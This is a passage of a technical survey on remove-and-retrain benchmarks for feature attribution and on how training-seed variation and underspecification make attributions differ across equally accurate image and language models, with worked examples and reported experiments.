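# Training-seed variation and underspecification in remove-and-retrain benchmarks of feature attribution

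## Feature attribution and the remove-and-retrain test

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input for its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Remove-and-retrain benchmarks test these methods by deleting the highest-scoring parts, training new models on what remains, and measuring how much accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such benchmark for deep networks and named it ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. Researchers still use it to argue that a new attribution method beats the old ones. Every ROAR score depends on two separate rounds of training, each partly subject to chance, so deciding what a good score is evidence for takes some care.

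### Attribution

An image classifier computes its answer from tens of thousands of pixel values using millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it gave that answer. An attribution method takes the trained model and one input and returns a number for each input feature, such as a pixel, a text token or a table column. Together these numbers are the attribution, which people usually view as a heat map when the input is an image.

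Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider how much each feature contributes to the output of a simple model, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. The gradient at this point is $(1,1)$, so a method that reports gradients credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of features. From the baseline $(0,0)$ it returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which adds up to the output. From the baseline $(1,0)$ it returns $(0,1)$, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. All three attributions are correct, but each measures something slightly different about the same model and input.

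A handful of methods come up again and again in the literature on remove-and-retrain tests:

- The gradient method scores a feature by the derivative of the class score with respect to it, that is, by how much a tiny change in the feature would move the output.
- Guided backpropagation computes the same gradient but sets the backward signal to zero wherever it turns negative at one of the network's rectifier units.
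- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled, so that feature $i$ receives $(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(b+u(x-b)\big)\,du$, where $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature.
- SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both add random noise to the input several times and compute an attribution for each noisy copy; SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the results, and VarGrad takes their variance.
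- Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, where it weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score and adds them into a coarse heat map.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory: it adds the features one at a time, in every possible order (in practice, a sample of orders), and credits each feature with the average change in output when it joins.
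- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, splitting it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same.

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two methods give nearly the same result when the noisy attributions average to about zero.

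### Faithfulness, and why there is no answer key

These methods disagree with one another, so users need a way to evaluate their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a heat map that highlights the bird in a bird photograph is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the branch behind the bird. A viewer cannot tell from the map which of the two the classifier used.

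Nobody knows the correct attribution for a network trained on ordinary data. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot supply it, because if they understood the model well enough to grade the explanation, they would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the relevant words or image regions do not help either, because they record what a model ought to use, and a faithful method must also explain wrong predictions. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation.

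Researchers usually treat an attribution as a prediction and test it. If certain pixels drive the output, deleting them should change the output a lot. An inference-time removal test deletes them and queries the explained model, which is the trained model whose predictions the attribution method explains. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) set the pattern for images by altering the most salient regions first and recording how fast the classifier's performance fell. In language processing, researchers often use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let $R$ be the set of tokens that the explanation singles out. Comprehensiveness is the fall in $s$ after deleting $R$, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall in $s$ after deleting everything except $R$, and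 should be small. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

A more basic objection is that deletion can create inputs unlike any in the training data. Take the model $x_1x_2$ again and suppose that $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in training. Setting $x_1$ to zero then produces $(0,1)$, a combination absent from the training data, and the output may reflect only how the model extrapolates. A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey poses the same problem. When accuracy falls on such inputs, the cause could be the loss of important pixels or the unfamiliar appearance of the image.

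Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses because modified images are unlike its training data. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on images modified the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost. Someone using an inference-time test, which involves no retraining, would have attributed all 76 to the removal of information.

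### The ROAR procedure

ROAR builds this retraining into the test. It runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the original data. This is the explained model; call its weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Use the explained model to compute an attribution for every image in the training set and every image in the test set.
3. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores and replace the top fraction $t$ with the channel mean, the average value of the colour channel in question. Hooker and colleagues used removal fractions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
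4. Train new models of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random initial weights. These are the evaluator models; call the weights of one of them $\hat\theta_{\text{new}}$.
5. Measure the evaluator models' accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method scores.
6. Do the same with two rankings that ignore the explained model altogether: a random choice of pixels, and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges in the image.

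In symbols, the score for one evaluator model at removal fraction $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\arg\max_i f_i\big(x'_t(\hat\theta);\,\hat\theta_{\text{new}}\big)=y\Big],$$

where $(x,y)$ is a test image with its label and $x'_t(\hat\theta)$ is that image after the deletions that the explained model's attribution dictates. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, write the procedure out as pseudocode, which makes its relation to the older tests plain. Skip the retraining, so that $\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta$, and what remains is an inference-time removal test.

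The test can be applied to other kinds of data with small changes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to tables of income and credit records. It averages the attribution scores over all training samples to produce a single ranking of the columns, so it removes the same columns from every row. It replaces the removed values with each column's training mean instead of the channel mean.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example had 16 features generated by $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{a}z/10+\mathbf{d}\eta+\epsilon/10$, and its label depended only on whether $z$ was positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ were nonzero, so only four features depended on $z$. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst ranking they could think of, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell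 quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 had been removed and the test began removing the four informative features.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" presents this result as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the goal is to find which features carry information about the label. The formula also allows another reading. All 16 features share the nuisance term $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal. A least-squares fit therefore puts weight on the 12 uninformative features in order to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. The fitted model uses those 12 features, so its accuracy drops when they are removed. An evaluator model retrained without them learns to cancel $\eta$ with the features it still has. On this reading, the inference-time test correctly showed that the explained model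 relies on the 12 features, while ROAR correctly showed that the label can be predicted without them.

### What ROAR found

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The accuracies below are for ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, and lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking that chose the pixels | Accuracy of evaluator models (%) |
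|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Sobel edge filter (control) | 65.94 |
| Random (control) | 63.53 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 |

Three well-known methods did worse than random removal on all three datasets, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy attributions without squaring them, could do even worse. On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02%, compared with 66.65% on intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on all three datasets at high removal fractions.

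It is odd for a method with access to the model to do worse than a random ranking. Cai and colleagues reproduced the result on smaller datasets and blamed it largely on negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. Suppose grass appears in photographs of both cows and sheep, and the explained model treats it mainly as evidence for sheep. ROAR removes the grass from sheep photographs, where it scores positively, but leaves it in cow photographs, where it scores negatively. Grass then appears only with cows, so an evaluator model trained on the altered data can learn a clue that was much weaker in the original. When Cai and colleagues ranked features by the size of the score regardless of sign, integrated gradients went from worse than random to better in one test, with accuracy 6% below that of the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues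 had already found that squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, moved all three basic methods slightly ahead of the random control.

That accounts for the losses to random removal, but an accuracy slightly below 63.53% is still far from 10%. The shape of the deleted region probably matters here. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods scattered their deletions over the image. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random deletion on CUB-200, another bird dataset. Retrained accuracy was 61.95% when scattered pixels covered 90% of each image and 5.33% when a single randomly placed rectangle covered the same area. The rectangle contains no information about any model, yet it did about as well as the best methods in the original benchmark did on that benchmark's datasets. Song and colleagues also blurred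 existing attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the explained model, and the average ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. I would not conclude from this that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are unfaithful.

Scattered random pixels were too easy a control for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which delete compact regions. Their margin over that control is therefore weak evidence of how well they track the explained model, though this doesn't make them unfaithful.

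Song and colleagues also construct a two-pixel case in which the label equals the first pixel and the explained model determines which pixel the attribution ranks higher. If every attribution is then processed so that the first pixel ranks higher, the attributions no longer contain any information about the model. The ROAR score still improves, because deleting the top-ranked pixel now always removes the one that determines the label.

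### Two rounds of training

Both rounds of training use random numbers. The program draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the training examples and, if the recipe includes dropout, switches off random units at each step. A pseudo-random generator supplies these numbers, and the training seed is the number that starts the generator. With the same seed, code and hardware, a run normally gives the same result. Changing only the seed gives a model with different weights, often with almost the same accuracy. The seed in step 1 of ROAR therefore affects which pixels are removed, and the seeds in step 4 affect how accurate the evaluator models are without them. Hooker and colleagues trained five evaluator models on each altered dataset because, as they note, retraining can produce slightly different models.

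They also acknowledge that the model under evaluation differs from the model that the attribution explains. They defend the test by arguing that if accuracy drops after the deletion, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the explained model too. If accuracy holds up, they argue, either those pixels were not useful to the explained model or other pixels carry the same information. The random rectangle is hard to reconcile with the first case, because accuracy collapses even though no explained model was used to choose the pixels.

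Published claims tend to overlook the difference between the model being explained and the retrained model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when its new method chose half the pixels for removal, retrained accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset fell to about 30%, lower than with any competing method. It concludes that the method best identifies the features essential to "the model's decision-making process". Shanklin and colleagues, who treat faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and one fixed model, leave ROAR outside their framework because it intervenes on the model itself. The formula for the ROAR score contains two sets of weights: $\hat\theta$, which determined the deletions, and $\hat\theta_{\text{new}}$, which did the classifying. Both would have had different values with other training seeds, and it is unclear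 which of the models in this procedure the score describes.

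## Why one training recipe produces many different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the training seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet two of these models gave different answers on 16% of the test images, on average. Equally accurate models can disagree because they can make different errors. Two models that each misclassify 24.1% of the images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 48.2% of all the images.

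### Underspecification and the Rashomon effect

A training pipeline includes the architecture, the training data, the optimiser and the final check on held-out examples. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with about the same error on those examples. Something arbitrary, such as the seed, then determines which one it returns.

In an underspecified pipeline, the cues a model relies on vary from seed to seed. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data, which should affect every seed in the same way. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they have judged cancerous, the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink, so every seed should produce a model that relies on it.

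Before deep learning, the statistician Breiman (2001) observed that a class of functions often contains many different members with about the same minimum error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. His main example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. No two of the three equations he gives as an illustration share more than one variable, so each implies that different variables matter. In what amounts to a seed experiment, he also trained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

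Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts cannot tell from a dataset which model generated it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to information lost during learning, which leaves gaps that several models can fill.

The Rashomon effect concerns which good models exist in a class, regardless of how they are found, while underspecification concerns which good models a particular pipeline could return. Separating the two helps with questions about seeds. For example, a class may contain infinitely many perfect models while a pipeline that always starts from the same weights returns the same one every time. Many researchers treat the two concepts as one. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes the 2020 experiments as a study of the Rashomon effect under another name, and Laberge, Pequignot and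 colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use the two terms as synonyms.

### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the effect a formal definition. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, let $L(h)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ on new data, and let $\epsilon\ge 0$ be a tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best:

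$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\Big\{h\in\mathcal H:\ L(h)\le \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}L(h')+\epsilon\Big\}.$$

This is a special case of their definition, which compares each model with a fixed reference model instead of the best one. A reference model is more practical because nobody knows the best model in the class, whereas a hospital may well already use a flowchart that can serve as the reference. If the reference model belongs to the class, the resulting set always contains the set defined above.

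The expected loss $L$ is also unknown, so researchers estimate it from a sample, in different ways. Laberge and colleagues include in the set every model whose training loss falls below a fixed threshold, which can leave the set empty. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) uses validation loss, which guards better against models that have merely memorised the training data.

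The definition doesn't include a training algorithm, and neither does Fisher and colleagues' importance measure. Their "model reliance" is the loss of one fixed model after scrambling a variable, divided by its loss before. They contrast this with the common practice of fitting one model with the variable and another without it, then comparing their losses. They argue that because this comparison involves two models, it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the variable. They call it algorithm reliance because the two models share a fitting algorithm. ROAR is closely related to this procedure, and uses an attribution method to select what to leave out.

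### Two weights and one correct answer

A model with two weights is enough to show how a seed can decide which features a model uses. Suppose two features are exact copies, $x_1=x_2=z$, and the target is also $z$. The model is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Write $v$ for the average of $z^2$ over the data. Half the mean squared error is then

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-z)^2\big]=\tfrac{v}{2}\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2 .$$

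Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect, so even at zero tolerance the Rashomon set is an infinite line. It contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(100,-99)$.

Gradient descent picks one point on this line. The derivative of the loss is $v(w_1+w_2-1)$ for both weights, so at learning rate $\eta$ each step adds the same amount, $-\eta v(w_1+w_2-1)$, to each of them. The sum approaches 1, provided that $\eta$ is below $1/v$. The difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. If it starts at $\delta$, training ends at

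$$(w_1,w_2)=\Big(\frac{1+\delta}{2},\ \frac{1-\delta}{2}\Big).$$

Here are two runs with $\eta v=\tfrac14$, which halves the remaining error in the sum at every step:

| Step | Run A: $(w_1,w_2)$ | Run B: $(w_1,w_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.8, −0.2) | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| 1 | (0.9, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.9) |
| 2 | (0.95, −0.05) | (−0.05, 0.95) |
| Limit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Where each run ends depends only on its initial weights, not on the order of the training examples. The two features are equal in every example, so every example moves both weights equally.

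Input times gradient multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, so in this linear model feature $i$ receives $x_iw_i$. At $z=2$ both runs correctly output 2, but the attribution is $(2,0)$ for run A and $(0,2)$ for run B. Both attributions are right, because changing $x_2$ does not affect the output of run A and changing $x_1$ does not affect the output of run B. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same numbers, because the model is linear. The attributions disagree because the two trained models differ, so the disagreement should not be counted against the attribution method.

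Adding weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes the seed irrelevant here. It also shrinks the difference between the weights, so both runs end with equal weights just below $\tfrac12$. The line of perfect models still exists, but the seed no longer affects which of them training ends near.

Exact copies are rare in real data, but near copies behave much the same. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be their average. The only perfect model is now $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but the model $(1,0)$, which ignores $x_2$, has a mean squared error of only 0.005, about half a percent of the target's variance. Gradient descent will eventually reach the perfect model, but it is slow to close the gap between the weights. At a learning rate of 0.5, ten steps bring the sum of the weights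 almost exactly to 1 but leave 95% of their initial difference. A run that stops once the error has almost levelled off will keep much of that difference.

D'Amour and colleagues studied near copies in medical genetics, where many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that analysts group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All performed about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. On a "non-British" group, their performance varied far more, and performance on the first group barely predicted performance on the second (rank correlation 0.135). Because the researchers chose different variants deliberately, the result shows how varied the good models are, but not how much models would vary with the seed.

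### Seeds reach only part of the set

Suppose a recipe draws the two initial weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The final value of $w_1$ is then normally distributed with mean $\tfrac12$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt2$. If $\sigma=0.1$, about 95% of runs end with $w_1$ between 0.36 and 0.64. A researcher who trained a hundred of these models would probably conclude that any good model must use both features about equally, even though the weights $(1,0)$ fit just as well. Initial weights like those of runs A and B become typical only when $\sigma$ is around 0.7.

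Varying the seed samples only the part of the Rashomon set that the recipe can reach, and it samples some regions of that part much more often than others. D'Amour and colleagues describe their own collections of models from different seeds as a conservative indicator of what the pipeline leaves open, far from an exhaustive search. Laberge and colleagues also warn that independently trained models may understate the spread. Large variation in attributions across seeds therefore shows that good models differ, but when the variation is small, good models may still differ in ways that this recipe never reaches. Only the reachable part matters, though, to someone who just wants to know whether a rerun of ROAR would give the same score.

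### Why equal accuracy does not keep attributions close

Two equally accurate models can have very different attributions, as the two-weight example shows. For any number $k$, the model $(1+k,-k)$ has zero loss and gives exactly the same output as run A on every input that can occur in the data. Its attribution by input times gradient is $((1+k)z,-kz)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2\,|kz|$ from run A's $(z,0)$. This distance can be arbitrarily large, so for this method, neither equal accuracy nor even perfect agreement on all real data limits how much two models' attributions can differ.

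A bound requires a stricter notion of similarity between models. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove one for methods that query the model with groups of features missing and combine the outputs. These include Shapley values and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. Let $\phi(f,x)$ be the attribution for model $f$ at input $x$, and let $d$ be the number of features. For both methods,

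$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\ \le\ 2\sqrt d\;\|f-f'\|_\infty ,$$

where the last factor is the largest gap between the outputs of the two models on any relevant input.

Suppose the two models' outputs never differ by more than $g$. A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, so swapping one model for the other shifts it by at most $2g$. The attribution has $d$ such scores, so it moves a distance of at most $2g\sqrt d$.

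Which inputs count as relevant depends on how the method removes features. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method has to replace it, and Lin and colleagues consider three ways to do this. Baseline removal inserts a fixed value. Marginal removal draws values from the data, ignoring the remaining features. Conditional removal draws values that are plausible given those features. The first two can create inputs that never occur in the data, so the bound must use the largest gap over all conceivable inputs. Conditional removal creates only realistic inputs, so the largest gap on real data is enough.

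The outputs of runs A and B differ by $|x_1-x_2|$, which is zero on real data but can be arbitrarily large elsewhere. If we replace $x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the input becomes $(z,0)$, where run A outputs $z$ and run B outputs 0. With conditional removal, $x_1=z$ implies $x_2=z$, so both models output $z$. If $z$ averages zero, both models then have the same Shapley values, $(z/2,z/2)$.

Lin and colleagues ran almost this experiment with two logistic regressions on four features. The first two features were identical, and the models had coefficients $[5,0,3,1]$ and $[0,5,3,1]$. Conditional removal gave the two models nearly equal Shapley values, while baseline and marginal removal could produce large differences. As they lowered the correlation between the first two features, the advantage of conditional removal shrank because the models then disagreed on real data too.

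Conditional removal gives $x_2$ half of the credit in run A, even though the weight on $x_2$ is zero. An attribution that credits a feature the model ignores is hard to call faithful to that model, even if it is stable across seeds. Conditional removal is also harder to carry out, because it requires estimating which values are plausible. Lin and colleagues used only baseline removal in their image experiments.

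Equally accurate models may also agree on ordinary photographs but respond differently to masked ones in an inference-time removal test. I don't know of a direct measurement of this in the experiments above, but the 50 ResNets provide related evidence. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of accuracy on pixelated ones. Pixelation differs from masking, but both produce images unlike the training data.

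Even where the bound applies, it may be too loose to help. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as one feature, $2\sqrt d$ is 448. If the probabilities from two models never differ by more than 0.01, the bound allows their attributions to lie up to 4.48 apart. That is a large distance for Shapley values that add up to a change in probability of at most 1. Lin and colleagues describe their results as conservative worst-case bounds.

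The bound also doesn't cover gradient methods. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x_1)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 anywhere, but it can change the derivative with respect to $x_1$ by as much as 10. Two models can therefore give nearly the same output on every input and still have very different gradients.

### How large Rashomon sets are in practice

For a linear model with squared loss, the exact Rashomon set is easy to describe. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 in mean squared error gives an ellipse of weights. It runs from about $(1.21,-0.21)$ to $(-0.21,1.21)$ and extends only 0.07 to either side of the line between them. The sum of the weights therefore varies little across the set, but how that sum is divided between the two weights varies widely.

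The exact computation is much harder for larger model classes. Laberge and colleagues call it intractable outside the linear case, and *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers usually train many models instead and count how many are good enough.

Spieker and colleagues trained models to predict a car's next action from a description of the surrounding traffic, and kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance on validation data. All 100 of their boosted decision-tree models qualified, with performance differing by no more than 2%, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did. These counts measure how often a recipe produces a good model, not the size of the set of good models. If a recipe returned the same good model every time, all 100 would still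 qualify. Here, though, the qualifying models differed in which features mattered.

The tolerance also matters. A 5% margin is wide compared with the spread in accuracy among the 50 ResNets, which was so small that almost any sensible tolerance would include all of them.

More data can narrow the range of good models, at least when the new examples separate features that were correlated in the original data. Poiret and colleagues found that explanations of near-optimal models converged as the training sample grew. More data would not help if one feature were an exact copy of another, because the two would also match in every new example.

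Larger networks trained on more data still disagree with each other. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 30 copies of a larger network pre-trained on 300 million images. Average accuracy rose to 86.2%, and disagreement between pairs of models fell from 16% to 6.4%. All 30 copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the last stage of training, so 6.4% probably understates the disagreement between copies trained from scratch.

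## How much attributions change when only the seed changes

Two equally accurate models may give the same answer for different reasons. To test this, researchers train a model many times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, and keep the models that are about equally accurate. They run the same attribution method on each one, usually on inputs that all the models classify the same way, and measure how similar the attributions are. In most of these experiments, the attributions differ substantially from seed to seed. How much they differ depends on the task, the size of the features and the measure of similarity.

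### Measures of agreement

An attribution is a list of feature scores, and two such lists can be compared in several ways. Pearson correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, ignoring their overall scale. Rank correlation does the same using only the order of the features. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two lists have in common. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores.

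These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Pair 1 is the attributions $(0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22)$ and $(0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28)$. Pair 2 is $(0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05)$ and $(0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$.

| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.85 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0% | 100% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The attributions in pair 1 are about four times as close by distance as those in pair 2, but the other three measures show complete disagreement in pair 1 and good agreement in pair 2. Both attributions in pair 1 are nearly flat, so tiny changes can reverse the order of the features. In pair 2 the order stays the same, but the top feature receives 70% of the total attribution in one case and 40% in the other.

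ROAR uses an attribution only to decide which features fall in the top fraction $t$, so the most relevant measure is top-k overlap, with $k$ set to that fraction of the features. This overlap needs a baseline, because two random rankings share a fraction $t$ of their top features on average. At a removal fraction of 90%, any two rankings have at least about 89% of their deleted pixels in common, even if they are exact opposites.

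Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measure agreement with a classifier. They train a logistic regression to guess which of two models, $a$ or $b$, produced a given attribution. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$, the consistency of a collection of models is

$$C = 1-\operatorname*{average}_{(a,b)}\; 2\,\big|M_{ab}-\tfrac12\big| .$$

Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5, and 0 when the classifier is always right.

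Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that would pick up small changes, and theirs can pick up extremely small ones. If two models' attributions match except at one corner pixel, which always gets 0.001 from the first model and 0 from the second, a classifier can learn to separate them perfectly. The consistency is then 0, even though the attributions have a correlation of almost 1. A low consistency score therefore means that a classifier can tell the two models' attributions apart, but the differences may be tiny.

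A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, so it is convenient to summarise them all at once. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare two ways of doing this for text, where each word gets a score. The signal-to-noise ratio uses the mean and variance of each word's score across seeds, and divides the variance of the means by the average of the variances. The second method correlates each model's attribution with the mean attribution, then averages the correlations.

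The correlation with the mean attribution can change when the signal-to-noise ratio does not. Suppose two seeds give four words the scores $(0,1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6,7)$. Swapping the seeds' scores for the second and fourth words gives $(0,5,2,7)$ and $(4,1,6,3)$. The mean attribution is still $(2,3,4,5)$ and each word's two scores still differ by 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged. But the two seeds' correlations with the mean fall from 1 to 0.75 and 0.12. Bogaert and colleagues use similar examples to argue for the correlation when comparing tasks or models. For studying a single text, they recommend box plots of each word's scores, because the correlation ignores a constant added to every score.

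Attributions from different seeds correlate more strongly with their mean than with each other, because averaging cancels much of the variation between seeds. If each attribution is a shared pattern plus independent noise of the same size, a correlation of $r$ between two models corresponds to a correlation of about $\sqrt r$ with the mean of many models. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean therefore corresponds to only about 0.5 between two models.

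### Image classifiers

Watson and colleagues trained several architectures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 to detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays. They retrained each architecture several times, changing the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. These are the consistency scores for SHAP, averaged over all the changes they tried:

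| Model | Data | Accuracy (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1 | 0.22 |
| Network with two hidden layers | Digits | 98.1 | 0.07 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | 99.0 | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4 | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7 | 0.33 |

Consistency was similar whether the seed, the data order or the dropout rate changed. For the network with two convolutional layers, it was 0.056 across seeds, 0.052 across data orders and 0.091 across dropout rates. Integrated gradients gave even lower scores, 0 for this network and 0.17 for the DenseNet.

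The support vector machine is a useful control because its training problem has a single best solution, so retraining should give nearly the same model. Its SHAP attributions were also nearly the same, which suggests that the networks' low scores come from differences between the trained models.

The scores near zero are hard to interpret because the measure is so sensitive. For a few pairs of digit networks, Watson and colleagues also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' distributions of SHAP values, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Between networks with different seeds it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so these differences were probably not tiny. On the X-rays, the attributions differed both in the lungs and heart and in the background of the image.

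### Fine-tuned language models

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, ran a larger experiment on text. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The seed determined the initial weights of the small classification head, the order of the articles and which units dropout switched off. All other layers started from the same pretrained weights in all 200 models.

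Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues compared only the 100 most accurate models, which all scored at least 95.4%, to keep differences in quality from affecting the comparison. They call these models statistically equivalent because a significance test found no significant difference between the best and the worst. A larger test set would reveal smaller differences, so fewer models would qualify.

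They then explained the models' predictions for two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation. For each text, they split the 100 attributions into two groups of 50, joined each group into one long list and correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times. The correlation was 0.15 for the first text and 0.42 for the second, where 1 would mean identical attributions and 0 unrelated ones. Using all 200 models gave almost the same values, 0.15 and 0.39, so a few bad models cannot be the cause of the low correlations.

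For a third article, the heat maps from two seeds mainly highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the heat map from another seed highlighted nouns for political actors, such as "parties" and "government". All three models classified the article correctly. A user who saw only one of these heat maps could conclude that the classifier relies on sentence structure or on political vocabulary, depending on the seed.

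Two texts are a small sample, and the gap between 0.15 and 0.42 shows how much the result can depend on the text. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, therefore repeated the design on tasks they could control. They again fine-tuned 200 models per dataset and kept 100 equivalent ones, using CamemBERT for French and RoBERTa, a similar model, for English. They measured stability by correlating each model's attribution with the mean of the other 99.

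Their simplest task was to classify 10,000 ten-word sentences by which name they contained, "John" or "James". Every selected model reached 100% accuracy, and the attributions were almost identical across seeds, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words in every sentence made the attributions slightly less stable, and the difference was statistically significant for almost all of the 80 texts they compared.

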